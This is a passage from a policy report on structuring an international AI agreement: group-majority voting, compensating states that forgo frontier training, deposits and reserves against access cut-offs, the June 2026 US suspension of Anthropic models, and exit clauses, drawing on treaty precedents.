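The industrialised countries had good reason to agree, because China and India had not yet joined and their growing production of refrigerators could have undone the cuts made elsewhere. The new voting rule was part of a larger bargain that included a fund for developing countries, so nobody can say how much the rule alone contributed to China's and India's decisions to join.

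The requirement for a second majority now protects the industrialised countries as well. Roughly three-quarters of the protocol's 198 parties count as developing, so if they all voted together under a plain two-thirds rule, they could set new limits over the objections of every industrialised country.

Under a clause quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, a decision to tighten a schedule binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice. But this power covers only chemicals that the protocol already controls. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A party therefore risks having others speed up its phase-out, but they can't impose a new kind of restriction by outvoting it. An AI agreement could likewise let a council adjust the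 training limit but require ratification before the agreement covered anything else, such as a country's use of existing models.

Group majorities also require a test for which group each state belongs to. Under the London text, a developing country qualified for special treatment, and so for the developing group, if its annual consumption of the main controlled chemicals was below 0.3 kilograms per person when it joined or at any time until 1999. AI negotiators would need a measure that is equally easy to check, such as the computing capacity on a state's territory.

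The parties have generally tightened the schedules by consensus, without using the double majority, so the rule's influence is hard to observe. If it works, it works by discouraging negotiators from proposing measures that one group would reject.

### The seabed agreement and the guaranteed American seat

The negotiators of the deep-seabed regime had to win over a powerful state that feared losing votes. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of humankind and created the International Seabed Authority to control mining there.

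The United States voted against the convention. President Reagan's government objected to several of its mining provisions, including compulsory transfers of technology and limits on production. It also complained that the Authority's decision-making didn't reflect American interests or financial contributions. A future review conference could have adopted changes to the mining system that would bind every member once three-quarters of them had ratified, even without the US Senate's consent.

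By the early 1990s the convention was close to taking effect, but hardly any industrialised states had joined. In 1990 the UN Secretary-General began talks to address their complaints, which led to a second agreement that rewrote the mining rules. The UN General Assembly (1994) adopted it on 28 July 1994 and urged states to apply it provisionally from 16 November, so that they could take part before ratifying. Wolfrum (1995), a legal scholar who analysed the new voting rules, considers the changes necessary to make the regime acceptable to more states.

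The Authority's main decision-making body is a Council of 36 members. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes the five groups from which the Assembly elects them: major consumers or importers of the minerals (four seats), the largest investors in seabed mining (four), major exporters (four), developing states with special interests (six), and members chosen for geographical balance (18).

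For voting, the agreement combines these groups into four chambers. The consumers, investors and exporters each form one chamber, and the developing states elected in the last two groups form the fourth. Substantive decisions normally need two-thirds of the Council, and they fail if a majority of any chamber opposes them. Three consumer states can therefore stop a measure that the other 33 members support.

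One of the four consumer seats is reserved for the state that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force on 16 November 1994. That state was the United States, so it can claim the seat permanently, even if another economy overtakes it. The NPT similarly fixed its privileged group with a cut-off date in 1967.

Even with this seat, the United States would need two other consumer states to block an ordinary decision, but a single member can block some others. The Council must adopt the rules for commercial mining by consensus, meaning that no member formally objects. Financial decisions depend on a committee that also works by consensus, and the five largest contributors have seats on it for as long as the Authority relies on members' contributions. The agreement also removed the review conference's power to bind states that refused its changes.

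Australia's delegate predicted that the agreement would create the conditions for universal participation, according to the UN General Assembly's *General Assembly Official Records* (1994). He was right about most industrialised countries. Germany, Japan, France and Britain all joined within three years. But the agreement gave them much more than blocking power, since it also dropped the production limits and compulsory technology transfers, so we can't conclude that the voting rules alone won them over.

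The United States signed the 1994 agreement and took part provisionally until 1998, but never ratified it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the convention in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate did not vote on it. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, enough to deny it the necessary two-thirds. Opponents argued that the convention would limit American sovereignty and send royalties to an international body. Many also thought that the United States already had the convention's navigation rights under customary law. Staying out was therefore a good alternative, and a better position on the Council did little to change that.

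### American seabed mining through 2026

The United States is preparing to license mining without the Authority. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) traces the policy to a 1980 law that lets the government license American companies to mine the international seabed. Congress meant the law as a stopgap until the treaty negotiations finished. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits, and in January 2026 the US ocean agency, NOAA, began accepting combined applications for exploration and commercial mining.

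The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day. It wants to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed. The firm's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga already hold exploration contracts from the Authority for part of this area.

In May 2026 NOAA certified a separate application from the company to explore 122,000 square kilometres. The US government considers seabed mining a freedom of the high seas, open to any state (Investing News Network, *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License*, 2026). Certification isn't yet a licence, and conservation groups have challenged it in court, alleging that NOAA withheld documents the public had a right to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

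The combined application was still pending in November, when the company said it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). That decision would only certify the application and start an environmental review, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). The government also awarded exploration leases in November (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026), but these cover American federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction.

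In July 2026, members of the Authority unanimously reaffirmed its exclusive right to regulate international mining and discussed asking an international tribunal about the legal consequences of mining outside the convention. But they still have no rules for commercial mining. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) expects negotiations to continue into 2027. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that 46 countries want a moratorium or a pause, while contractors have been spending less on exploration than planned, which they blame on the lack of rules.

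The consensus requirement has probably contributed to the delay, along with scientific uncertainty and disputes about sharing the profits. As a Council member, the United States could have blocked mining rules it disliked, but it couldn't have made the others adopt rules faster. Blocking power is little use to a state that wants to go ahead and can do so alone. A frontier state that wanted to train a larger system would be in the same position if raising the limit always required every group's agreement.

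Negotiators should also find out who must approve ratification before they offer a state voting rights in exchange for its consent. The 1994 concessions satisfied the American administration at the time, but a third of the Senate remained opposed. Developing countries had already given up much of their voting strength, and they didn't get it back when the United States stayed out. An AI agreement could instead reserve a special seat or veto for states that ratify by a set date.

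### Equal votes and unequal influence

Many organisations seldom use their formal voting rules. The WTO's rules allow majority voting with one vote for each member, but in practice its members decide by consensus. The UN General Assembly adopts about three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote, although the UN Charter provides for majority votes.

Payton argues that states push for consensus when they expect to be in the voting minority, whether or not they are major powers. Rich countries are usually in the minority where each state has one vote, while poor countries are in the minority where votes depend on financial contributions, as in the IMF. Consensus appears to give the minority a veto it lacks under the formal rules.

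The veto is useful to a state only if it can afford to attend the meetings, because consensus usually requires only that nobody present objects. Representatives of 85 member states, about half of the membership, attended the Seabed Authority's Assembly in July 2026, so the other half could not have objected to any decision made there.

States that do attend may have good reasons to keep quiet. Steinberg argues that in the GATT and the WTO, consensus gave every member a formal veto, while the United States and Europe used their market power to shape what the others would accept. The large economies also learned from the procedure how far they could push before smaller ones resisted. On an AI council, a government whose hospitals and tax offices ran on American models might hesitate to block an American proposal alone.

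A group majority protects such a government better than a veto of its own, because several states share the blame for blocking. But a frontier state might still pressure or pay members one at a time. In the 20-state council, the ten others can block a measure only while at least five of them refuse to support it.

The voting rule used when consensus fails also matters. Payton says states bargain "in the shadow of the vote", meaning that they judge each offer by what would happen if talks broke down. If the 20-state council falls back on a simple majority of weighted votes, the frontier states can let the talks fail and then win the vote. If it falls back on a majority in every group, the frontier states have to meet the objections of at least half the middle powers. Governments should therefore read the fallback clause first when a draft promises decisions by consensus.

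### Which AI decisions should need every group

Requiring every group's agreement makes sense for decisions that could take away what persuaded a group to join, but requiring it for everything else would bring the council to a halt. Maggi and Morelli's model supports treating high-stakes decisions differently, because outvoted members have more to gain by defying the majority on them. However, the members in the model are all alike, so it can't show whether group majorities would be enough protection.

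Changes to the training limit belong on the protected list. Lowering the limit could ban a middle power's largest planned system, and raising it could expose every member to risks it had joined to avoid. But a group that wanted a looser limit could get one by blocking every change, because the same limit would allow more as algorithms improved. If algorithms became twice as efficient each year, a limit that stayed the same for three years would allow the equivalent of eight times as much training.

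Drafters can avoid this by writing a schedule into the agreement that lowers the computing limit as efficiency rises. An independent technical body would measure efficiency, and the council could depart from the schedule only with a majority in every group. When they ratified, states would then know how the limit was likely to change.

Admitting a new member requires every group's agreement because it changes the balance of votes within a group. If a third state joined the two frontier states, a majority of that group would still be two, so neither original member could any longer block a decision alone. Frontier states could also fill the group of other states with friendly governments. Moving a state between groups or changing the voting rules carries the same risk.

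If many more states join than the council can seat, the seats will have to rotate. In Caro-Burnett's model, rotating votes can work as well as fixed weights. In one extension of the model, the organisation may have to promise more voting weight later to a state that currently has no vote, to keep it taking part.

Cutting off a member's access to frontier models should also require every group's agreement, and the wording of the default, which applies when no decision is reached, is crucial. Under the seabed agreement, when the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of every chamber. If the Council does not decide within the set period, normally 60 days, the plan is approved, so deadlock favours the applicant. An AI agreement could similarly continue a member's access unless every group voted to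 end it.

Emergencies call for an exception, because waiting for three majorities could be disastrous if, for example, thieves were copying a model from a member's data centre. A simple majority of the council could suspend access for 30 days, after which access would return unless every group agreed to extend the suspension. Under any voting rule, a frontier state could still order its companies to cut off a customer, but this one would make such an order a clear breach.

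The technical body should be able to start inspections without a vote. If inspections needed every group's approval, a frontier state could block an inspection of its own companies. An ordinary majority can decide reporting formats, staff appointments and routine spending, since no state is likely to leave over them and deadlock would do more harm than occasionally outvoting a state.

Members will still argue about which voting rule applies to a decision. A majority might describe a cut-off as technical maintenance, or a group might try to block an inspection by calling it a change to the limit. The Security Council had this problem early on because its permanent members claimed they could veto the decision on whether a question was procedural, and so exempt from the veto. An AI agreement could avoid this double veto by listing the protected decisions, leaving everything else to a majority,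 and having a standing legal panel settle disputes within a few days.

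## Compensating excluded states and making the promises believable

Voting rules can stop a council from taking away a state's access to frontier models, but only if the state has access in the first place. Few governments will give up the right to build frontier AI without compensation. The compensation has to be worth at least as much as what they give up, and they have to lose it if they break the rules. It also has to continue after they have given up whatever made others willing to compensate them, which is the hardest part to arrange.

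### What counts as compensation

A benefit compensates a state only if the state wouldn't have had it anyway. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn that some ways of sharing the gains from AI across borders may be redundant, because markets already spread much of the technology. When they wrote, people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so an offer to let a middle power buy subscriptions would have added nothing.

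A frontier state can also cause the loss it offers to repair. Dennis and colleagues describe how it might restrict trade in technology that would otherwise have spread, then ease the restrictions in return for an agreement that mainly protects its lead. The other state may be right to accept, but it may waver once the pressure lifts, as Malaysia did over its US trade deal.

Overpaying can also encourage recipients to do more of what they are paid to stop. Under the Kyoto Protocol's carbon market, factories that made a refrigerant could earn credits for destroying a byproduct, the powerful greenhouse gas HFC-23. The credits were worth far more than the destruction cost, and some factories appear to have produced extra HFC-23 to destroy it. A government could similarly announce a frontier training project so that others would pay it to stop. Negotiators can reduce this risk by basing payments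 on the capacity a state had before talks began.

Making payment depend on compliance also creates a risk for the state being paid. The payment in the three-state example worked only because the permanent loser would forfeit it by defying a decision. Somebody must therefore be able to stop the payment, and they could also stop it when the state has complied.

### Why a promise of access may fail

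Suppose a middle power values its AI programme at 6 a year, and a frontier state would gain 10 a year if the programme closed. In return for closure, the frontier state offers model access that costs 7 a year to provide and is worth 7 a year to the middle power. If both keep their word, the middle power gains 1 a year overall and the frontier state gains 3.

In the first few years, the frontier state has reason to keep its promise. If it cut off access, the middle power would restart its programme, and the frontier state would lose 10 a year to save 7. But over time the programme's engineers take other jobs and its chips go out of date. By the fifth year, a restarted programme would be worth only 2 a year after the cost of rebuilding it. The frontier state can then reduce access until it is worth barely more than 2, and the middle power will still do better to accept this than to restart.

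A government that foresees this will refuse the offer. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the programme is worth 60 to it. Joining brings 7 a year for four years and about 2 a year afterwards, which is worth only 37. The refusal leaves both sides worse off, because joining would have been worth 70 to the middle power if the frontier state had kept its promise.

Ukraine faced the same commitment problem with Russia's promise to respect its borders. The problem can arise even when leaders make a promise sincerely, since they may be out of office when it becomes tempting to break. Promising a larger annual amount hardly helps. Even if the frontier state offered its whole gain of 10 a year, joining would be worth only about 48 to the middle power, which would expect the same cut in year five.

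Two changes would make the middle power accept. One is an arrangement that keeps access from falling below about 5.5 a year. The other is an extra payment of about 23 at the start, when the middle power can still refuse.

The example leaves out other countries, whose reactions may give a frontier state more to lose by breaking a promise. If a frontier state has similar agreements with thirty governments and cheats one of them, the other twenty-nine will notice, and some may still be able to restart their programmes. A state is therefore better protected by joining a common arrangement than by negotiating alone.

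Dennis and colleagues add that a broken promise can leave a state worse off than no promise at all. A country that builds its hospitals and tax offices around a foreign model and then loses it will suffer more than one that never had it.

### The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

In the late 1980s India and China used far fewer ozone-damaging chemicals per person than rich countries did. They argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay to repair it. They also feared having to buy substitutes from the few Western companies that held the patents. The original 1987 protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply but no dedicated funding, and neither India nor China joined.

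At the London meeting of June 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund. It pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemicals. If a refrigerator factory needs new equipment and a more expensive coolant, the fund covers both, minus anything the factory saves by switching. The US government at first resisted the fund, partly because it feared a precedent for climate talks, and the parties wrote into their decision that the fund set no precedent. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million available if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

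Besides offering money and the new voting rule as inducements to join, the protocol restricts its members' trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, so staying out would have become more costly as more countries joined.

An executive committee controls the fund, with seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If it can't reach consensus, it votes by the same kind of double majority as the protocol's parties, so donors can't redirect the money by themselves and recipients can't award themselves larger grants.

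Donors have paid the fund more than $4 billion since 1991. They renegotiate its budget every three years and set it at $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The fund pays for large projects in instalments. In 1999, for example, it agreed to give China $150 million over about ten years to close its factories that made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-damaging chemicals. Each year's payment depended on proof that production had fallen.

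The protocol also gives developing countries some protection if the money stops. It recognises that their ability to comply depends on finance and technology from the other parties. A country that can't meet its obligations because this help has fallen short can notify the protocol's secretariat. The other parties then can't begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the matter. This weakens a donor's right to complain about non-compliance if it has withheld money.

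Developing countries ended nearly all their production and use of CFCs by 2010, and every member state of the United Nations has joined the protocol. The payments didn't prevent all cheating. In 2018 scientists using independent measurements of the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. The fund's own checks had missed the violation. Scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again.

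After CFCs, donors wanted developing countries to give up a second group of chemicals and then a third, and each step required new consent. This is probably why donors kept paying. The states excluded under the nuclear treaty had no such recurring leverage after they agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely.

An AI agreement could copy the instalments, the divided control and the link between payment and obligation, but it couldn't easily provide a benefit as lasting as the one the money bought. A factory that has switched to a new coolant belongs to its owner and keeps working if the fund closes. A country that accepts model access instead of building its own systems needs the supplier to keep providing that access.

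### Virus samples and the vaccines made from them

For decades, countries sent flu samples free of charge to a network of laboratories run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories used the samples to track flu and passed suitable strains to vaccine makers. By early 2007, Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. Its government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. But Indonesia was unlikely to get enough vaccine in a pandemic, because rich countries had already reserved much of the world's production capacity.

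Indonesia stopped sending flu virus samples. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected to a system in which poor countries gave away viruses but couldn't afford the resulting vaccines. Critics said that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians. Because flu viruses keep changing, the laboratories needed new samples every year, so Indonesia would still have bargaining power after a delivery.

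Countries agreed on WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011, after four years of negotiation. Under the framework, countries continue to share flu viruses, and companies that receive them sign contracts with WHO. A vaccine maker must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced or reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the virus-sharing network also together pay about $28 million a year towards its costs and pandemic preparation.

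The contracts are binding, which makes them clearly better than a general promise of fairness. But they have not been tested in a flu pandemic, and they offer weak protection if a company's government decides to keep the doses at home. During the 2009 flu pandemic, Australia made its main vaccine producer supply Australians before exporting doses that the United States had ordered.

WHO's members tried to extend the exchange to other diseases in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it as donations. The members left the details to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish that annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend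 negotiations*.

The countries negotiating the pandemic agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 they gave themselves another year (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The African countries proposed a system in which the country that finds a pathogen keeps control of the samples and raw data, and users accept legal obligations early. The European Union's proposal relies more on existing laboratories and databases, with different conditions for different users.

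The main dispute is over when a company becomes bound to give something back. In December 2025 more than 80 states, mostly developing countries, submitted draft contracts that would tie access to enforceable obligations from the start. The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that strict contracts at the earliest stage of research could slow scientists, burden small firms and drive users to other sources. Both arguments have merit, because many users of pathogen data will never make anything they could share.

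Researchers can now design some vaccines from a published genetic sequence without receiving the virus, so a country may lose its leverage as soon as the data is online. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want anonymous access to sequences. Developing countries fear that they would then have to share their data with no guarantee of receiving the vaccines, because WHO couldn't collect from a company it couldn't identify.

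The September round ended without consensus even on what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", although delegates saw their positions converging (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After the next round, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target. On 13 November, negotiators reported significant progress and planned three more rounds for January, February and March (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*).

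The delay has kept the whole agreement from taking effect for a year and a half, but it has also preserved the developing countries' bargaining power, because they can still refuse to ratify if the annex gives them too little. Excluded states in an AI negotiation should likewise be wary of ratifying a ban while the terms of access are under discussion.

### What frontier states could offer

Dennis and colleagues group the possible benefits into AI systems, the resources used to develop them, and the money they earn. For a state that has agreed not to train frontier models, the practical choices are model access, computing power, revenue and help using AI. The table shows how much security and control the provider would give up by offering each one. The last column is an inference from how each benefit works.

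| Benefit | What the provider risks | How easily it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model access through the developer's servers | Some misuse, which the developer can monitor and limit | Within hours |
| Downloadable models | Permanent loss of control over every copy | It can't recall copies, but can withhold newer models |
| Cloud computing | Use for forbidden training, which the provider can partly detect | Within hours |
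| Chips in the recipient's country | Forbidden training, resale or theft | It can't easily take them back, but can stop repairs and replacements |
| Revenue | Little direct security risk, but no control over spending | Before the next payment |
| Help with using AI | Little | It can stop future help, but the skills and equipment remain |

Access through the developer's servers is the closest substitute for having a frontier model. The developer keeps the model and can block dangerous requests, which suits the frontier state but leaves the recipient completely dependent. Price can also be an obstacle. At the prices Dennis and colleagues used in early 2025, a month of moderate use of one leading model cost about $18, or 17% of monthly income per person in Ethiopia. Prices for a given level of capability have generally been falling, but a promise of access should still specify how much use it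 includes.

Once an excluded state has downloaded a model, frontier states can't revoke its access, but they also can't recall the copies if someone discovers that the model can help make a biological weapon. Frontier states are therefore most likely to share the models that matter least to them, and the recipient's copy falls behind once developers release a better model.

Computing power is a flexible benefit that a country can use for research, public services or its own smaller models. But it is awkward compensation for a ban on training, because the country could use the same chips for the banned training. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify customers' workloads to detect the training of high-risk models. Chips with built-in controls might eventually do the same in other countries' data centres, but researchers have yet to establish whether such controls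 would work. The controls would also give the provider another way to switch the chips off.

Money raises fewer security concerns, and a government can spend it on whatever it needs most, but it is hard to get anyone to pay. In 2023 only five of 31 donor countries met the United Nations' foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to share part of any profits above a very high threshold. Companies may agree more readily while the profits are hypothetical, but that doesn't ensure they will keep the promise. OpenAI capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

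A public fund could instead buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends to excluded states. The fund would own the shares, so its income wouldn't depend on a new decision each year. That income would fall, however, if the companies did badly or paid no dividends.

Help with using AI includes training people, building networks and adapting software to local languages. It would matter most to poorer countries, where many people lack the internet connection they need to use an AI subscription. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people were online in 2023. Cables and trained staff remain when the aid stops, though some of the staff may emigrate. A rich middle power such as South Korea would gain little from this help, so an agreement that covers both rich and poor countries would still need to offer model access or money.

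No single benefit makes up for what excluded states lose while also being safe for the provider to give and hard to take back. The benefits that recipients can keep are either risky to give, like downloadable models, or only partial substitutes for frontier AI.

### The June 2026 cut-off

Governments can now use an actual case to judge how secure access to foreign models is. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic began sharing its Mythos model with only a limited group of companies and institutions, because it considered the model too good at finding software flaws for general release. About 200 firms had access by early June, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Anthropic also extended access to institutions in fifteen partner countries.

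Less than two weeks after that extension, on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 was a version with fewer safeguards for selected cyber defenders. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees (Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026)). Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, the company switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)).

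The government feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Before the order, American export controls had focused on chips and the tools behind AI, not on access to AI itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, calls the order a reversal, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

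The two models came back on different schedules.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Off for all users | Off for all users |
| 26 June | Still off | US government allows release to "certain trusted partners" |
| 30 June | US government lifts the export controls | US government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Available worldwide | Anthropic says access is restored, but other accounts describe a narrower return |

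The letter that ended the controls on 30 June covered both models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Accounts differ on who could then use Mythos. Anthropic's update of 1 July says that access to both models was restored and doesn't distinguish American from foreign users. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that only a set of American organisations had regained access to Mythos on 26 June, and that Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) also mentions only American organisations. These accounts are compatible if "restored" meant that access was legal again, but they don't establish when the institutions in the fifteen partner countries could use Mythos again.

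The cut-off lasted less than three weeks for Fable, and the government wasn't trying to extract concessions from other countries. Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, so most customers had an alternative. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the United States would use access to coerce its partners, but strong evidence that a developer's promise can't bind its government and that foreign customers may get no warning.

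Switching to another American supplier might not have helped. OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the US government had approved, at the administration's request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune (2026)). Foreign governments could reasonably conclude that their access also depends on those interests.

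American customers lost access too, which gave the US government a reason to settle the matter quickly. If developers learn to verify nationality, a future order could cut off foreigners alone, and fewer people with influence in Washington would have cause to complain.

### Making access harder to revoke

An agreement can't remove a frontier state's power over companies on its own territory. But it can leave the recipient with something to use if access stops, or make the frontier state lose more by cutting off access.

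**Assets held abroad.** A frontier state could install a model on chips inside the recipient's country, under guard and with limits on copying, so that the recipient could keep running it after an order like the one in June. But the copy would become outdated, the chips would need spare parts, and thieves would have another place to steal the model from. The June controls also covered transfers of the models within a foreign country as well as exports to it, so American officials could try to forbid the use of a copy already abroad. A recipient that defied them would risk losing the next model.

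The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank shows how a reserve under international control can work. The agency opened it at a plant in eastern Kazakhstan in 2017 and filled it in 2019, with about $150 million from governments and a private foundation. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill the core of one large power reactor. A country can buy this fuel if its supply fails and it can't find any on the market. It must also be under IAEA safeguards, with no finding against it by the agency. The IAEA's board set these conditions in advance and its director general applies them, so a supplier that stops deliveries can't veto the replacement.

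An AI equivalent of the nuclear fuel bank would store frontier models and enough chips to run them in a neutral country, under an international body. Its main weakness is that a model may be out of date within a year, while uranium keeps for decades. The reserve would therefore depend on developers to deliver each new model, and a frontier state could stop those deliveries too. A single site holding several companies' best models would also be a target for capable spy services. Even the fuel bank depends on neighbouring states, because Kazakhstan is landlocked and shipments have to cross Russia or China.

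**Payment in advance.** Other states can't withhold money or equipment in a later dispute if they have already delivered it, but the recipient may take it and then break its own promise. In the earlier example, the middle power could collect the extra 23 and secretly keep its programme running. Paying in instalments as the state dismantles its capacity reduces that risk. The Multilateral Fund paid China this way for dismantling its CFC factories.

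A deposit protects both sides better. The frontier state would place money in an account that a third party controls, and the middle power would receive it only if access stopped without good reason. In the example, a deposit of about 35 would make joining worthwhile even if the middle power expected the frontier state to cheat in year five. To remove the frontier state's temptation to cheat, the deposit would have to be about 50, the amount it would save by cutting access from 7 to 2 indefinitely. The account should be somewhere neither side controls. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022. They could do this because Russia kept the money within their reach.

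**Mutual dependence.** A country that hosts a frontier state's data centres or, like the Netherlands, controls a bottleneck in that state's supply chain has some protection against being cut off. Unlike a deposit, this protection requires no treaty, but few countries have it. Governments also sometimes cut off a partner despite the loss to themselves. Russia cut most of its pipeline gas to the European Union in 2022, although the EU was its largest gas customer.

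**Independent decisions on cut-offs.** An agreement could require a panel of judges or technical experts to approve any cut-off, with written reasons and a chance for the recipient to reply. A panel could have asked for more than verbal evidence for the June order on Fable, but it couldn't have stopped the order, because Anthropic has to obey American law whatever a panel decides. A frontier state would also insist on acting at once in an emergency. The 30-day emergency suspension suggested for the 20-state council would have been long enough to cover the June order.

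The panel would have more effect if it also controlled the deposit. Suppose the frontier state suspends access and the panel finds after 30 days that the reasons no longer hold. The frontier state could still refuse to restore access, but the panel would release the money to the recipient, which could buy computing power elsewhere. The remaining weakness is that a frontier state that appoints most of the panel will seldom lose its deposit. The voting rule for appointing members therefore needs the same protection as the rule for changing the training limit.

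## Setting terms, review dates and exit rights

Deposits and reserves protect a state against losing what others promised it. Negotiators can also limit how long the state stays excluded, which reduces the loss they have to compensate for.

### What a time limit is worth

The value of a time limit depends on when a state could have used the forbidden capability. Suppose a country with an annual discount factor of 0.9 faces a ban on frontier training. It could train a modest system now, and the right to do so is worth 1 a year to it indefinitely. It loses 10 under a permanent ban and about 6.5 under a ten-year ban, so the time limit is worth about 3.5 to it.

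The second country is poor but growing fast. The right to train is worth nothing to it for ten years and 5 a year after that. It would lose about 17.4 under a permanent ban, all of it after the first ten years, and nothing under a ten-year ban. A state that expects to grow stronger therefore values a time limit most. Frontier states may resist the limit because the ban would end just as it began to restrain a new competitor.

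An impatient government gains much less from a time limit. With a discount factor of 0.7, the second country values its loss from a permanent ban at only about 0.5, so a time limit would hardly affect its decision. The right to train may also be worth less by the time the ban ends, because a country that has trained nothing for ten years will have few engineers who know how.

### Four ways to limit exclusion

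A fixed-term agreement ends on a set date unless its members renew it. Scheduled renegotiation obliges members to meet and discuss new terms, but they may fail to agree. Automatic adjustment changes votes or limits by a formula, for example as members' use of a shared system grows. A withdrawal clause lets one state leave while the others remain in the agreement.

Treaties often combine fixed terms, review dates and exit rights, and their effect depends on what happens if members can't agree. Excluded states can demand better terms for renewing a ban if it lapses without agreement, but if the old terms continue, the states they favour can wait. The way a fixed term is written can also weaken it, as happened when the non-proliferation treaty's members made the treaty permanent in 1995.

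The IMF has no automatic way to adjust its members' votes, which depend largely on their financial quotas. An opinion column, GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*, cites reports that applying the 2010 quota formula again would raise China's voting power by more than 7 percentage points. The United States would lose around 2.5 points and its veto, which it can use to block the change. Chatham House's *The IMF must keep pace with a changing world economy* (2025) suggests a compromise that would give China and some other emerging economies more weight without creating new vetoes. An automatic formula would have avoided this dispute, though the United States might have refused to join a fund that could take away its veto without its agreement.

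### Exit clauses as insurance for weak states

The political scientists Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans (2024) argue in *Insuring the Weak* that weak states join organisations run by stronger ones because they can protect themselves with either a veto or a right to leave. Their earlier working paper of the same name models the argument. In the model, a core group of states can win any vote, so after a weak group joins, the core can adopt policies that benefit itself at the weak group's expense.

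Suppose membership is initially worth 5 to the weak group, and it would lose 4 through disruption and damaged reputation if it left without a legal right to do so. The core can then take up to 9 from the weak group, because staying at a net loss of 4 is no worse than leaving. If the weak group foresees this, it won't join. If it can leave freely, the core can take no more than 5, so joining can't leave the weak group worse off. A veto would let it keep the whole 5, which is why a state with a veto has less need of an exit clause.

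The working paper tests whether real organisations follow this pattern by combining existing datasets on voting rules and withdrawal clauses. It covers the founding treaties of 264 organisations created between 1944 and 2014.

| Voting rule | Organisations | With a withdrawal clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41% |
| Majority, one vote per state | 122 | 70 | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 | 77% |

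Weighted votes usually favour powerful states, so weak states have the most to fear from them. Organisations that did not require unanimity were still more likely to have withdrawal clauses when the researchers accounted for differences such as the organisation's subject, its size and how unequal its founders were in power, although missing data reduced this comparison to 171 organisations. The estimated chance of a clause was about 40% under unanimity and almost 70% under other voting rules. Clauses were also more common where the founders' power was more unequal.

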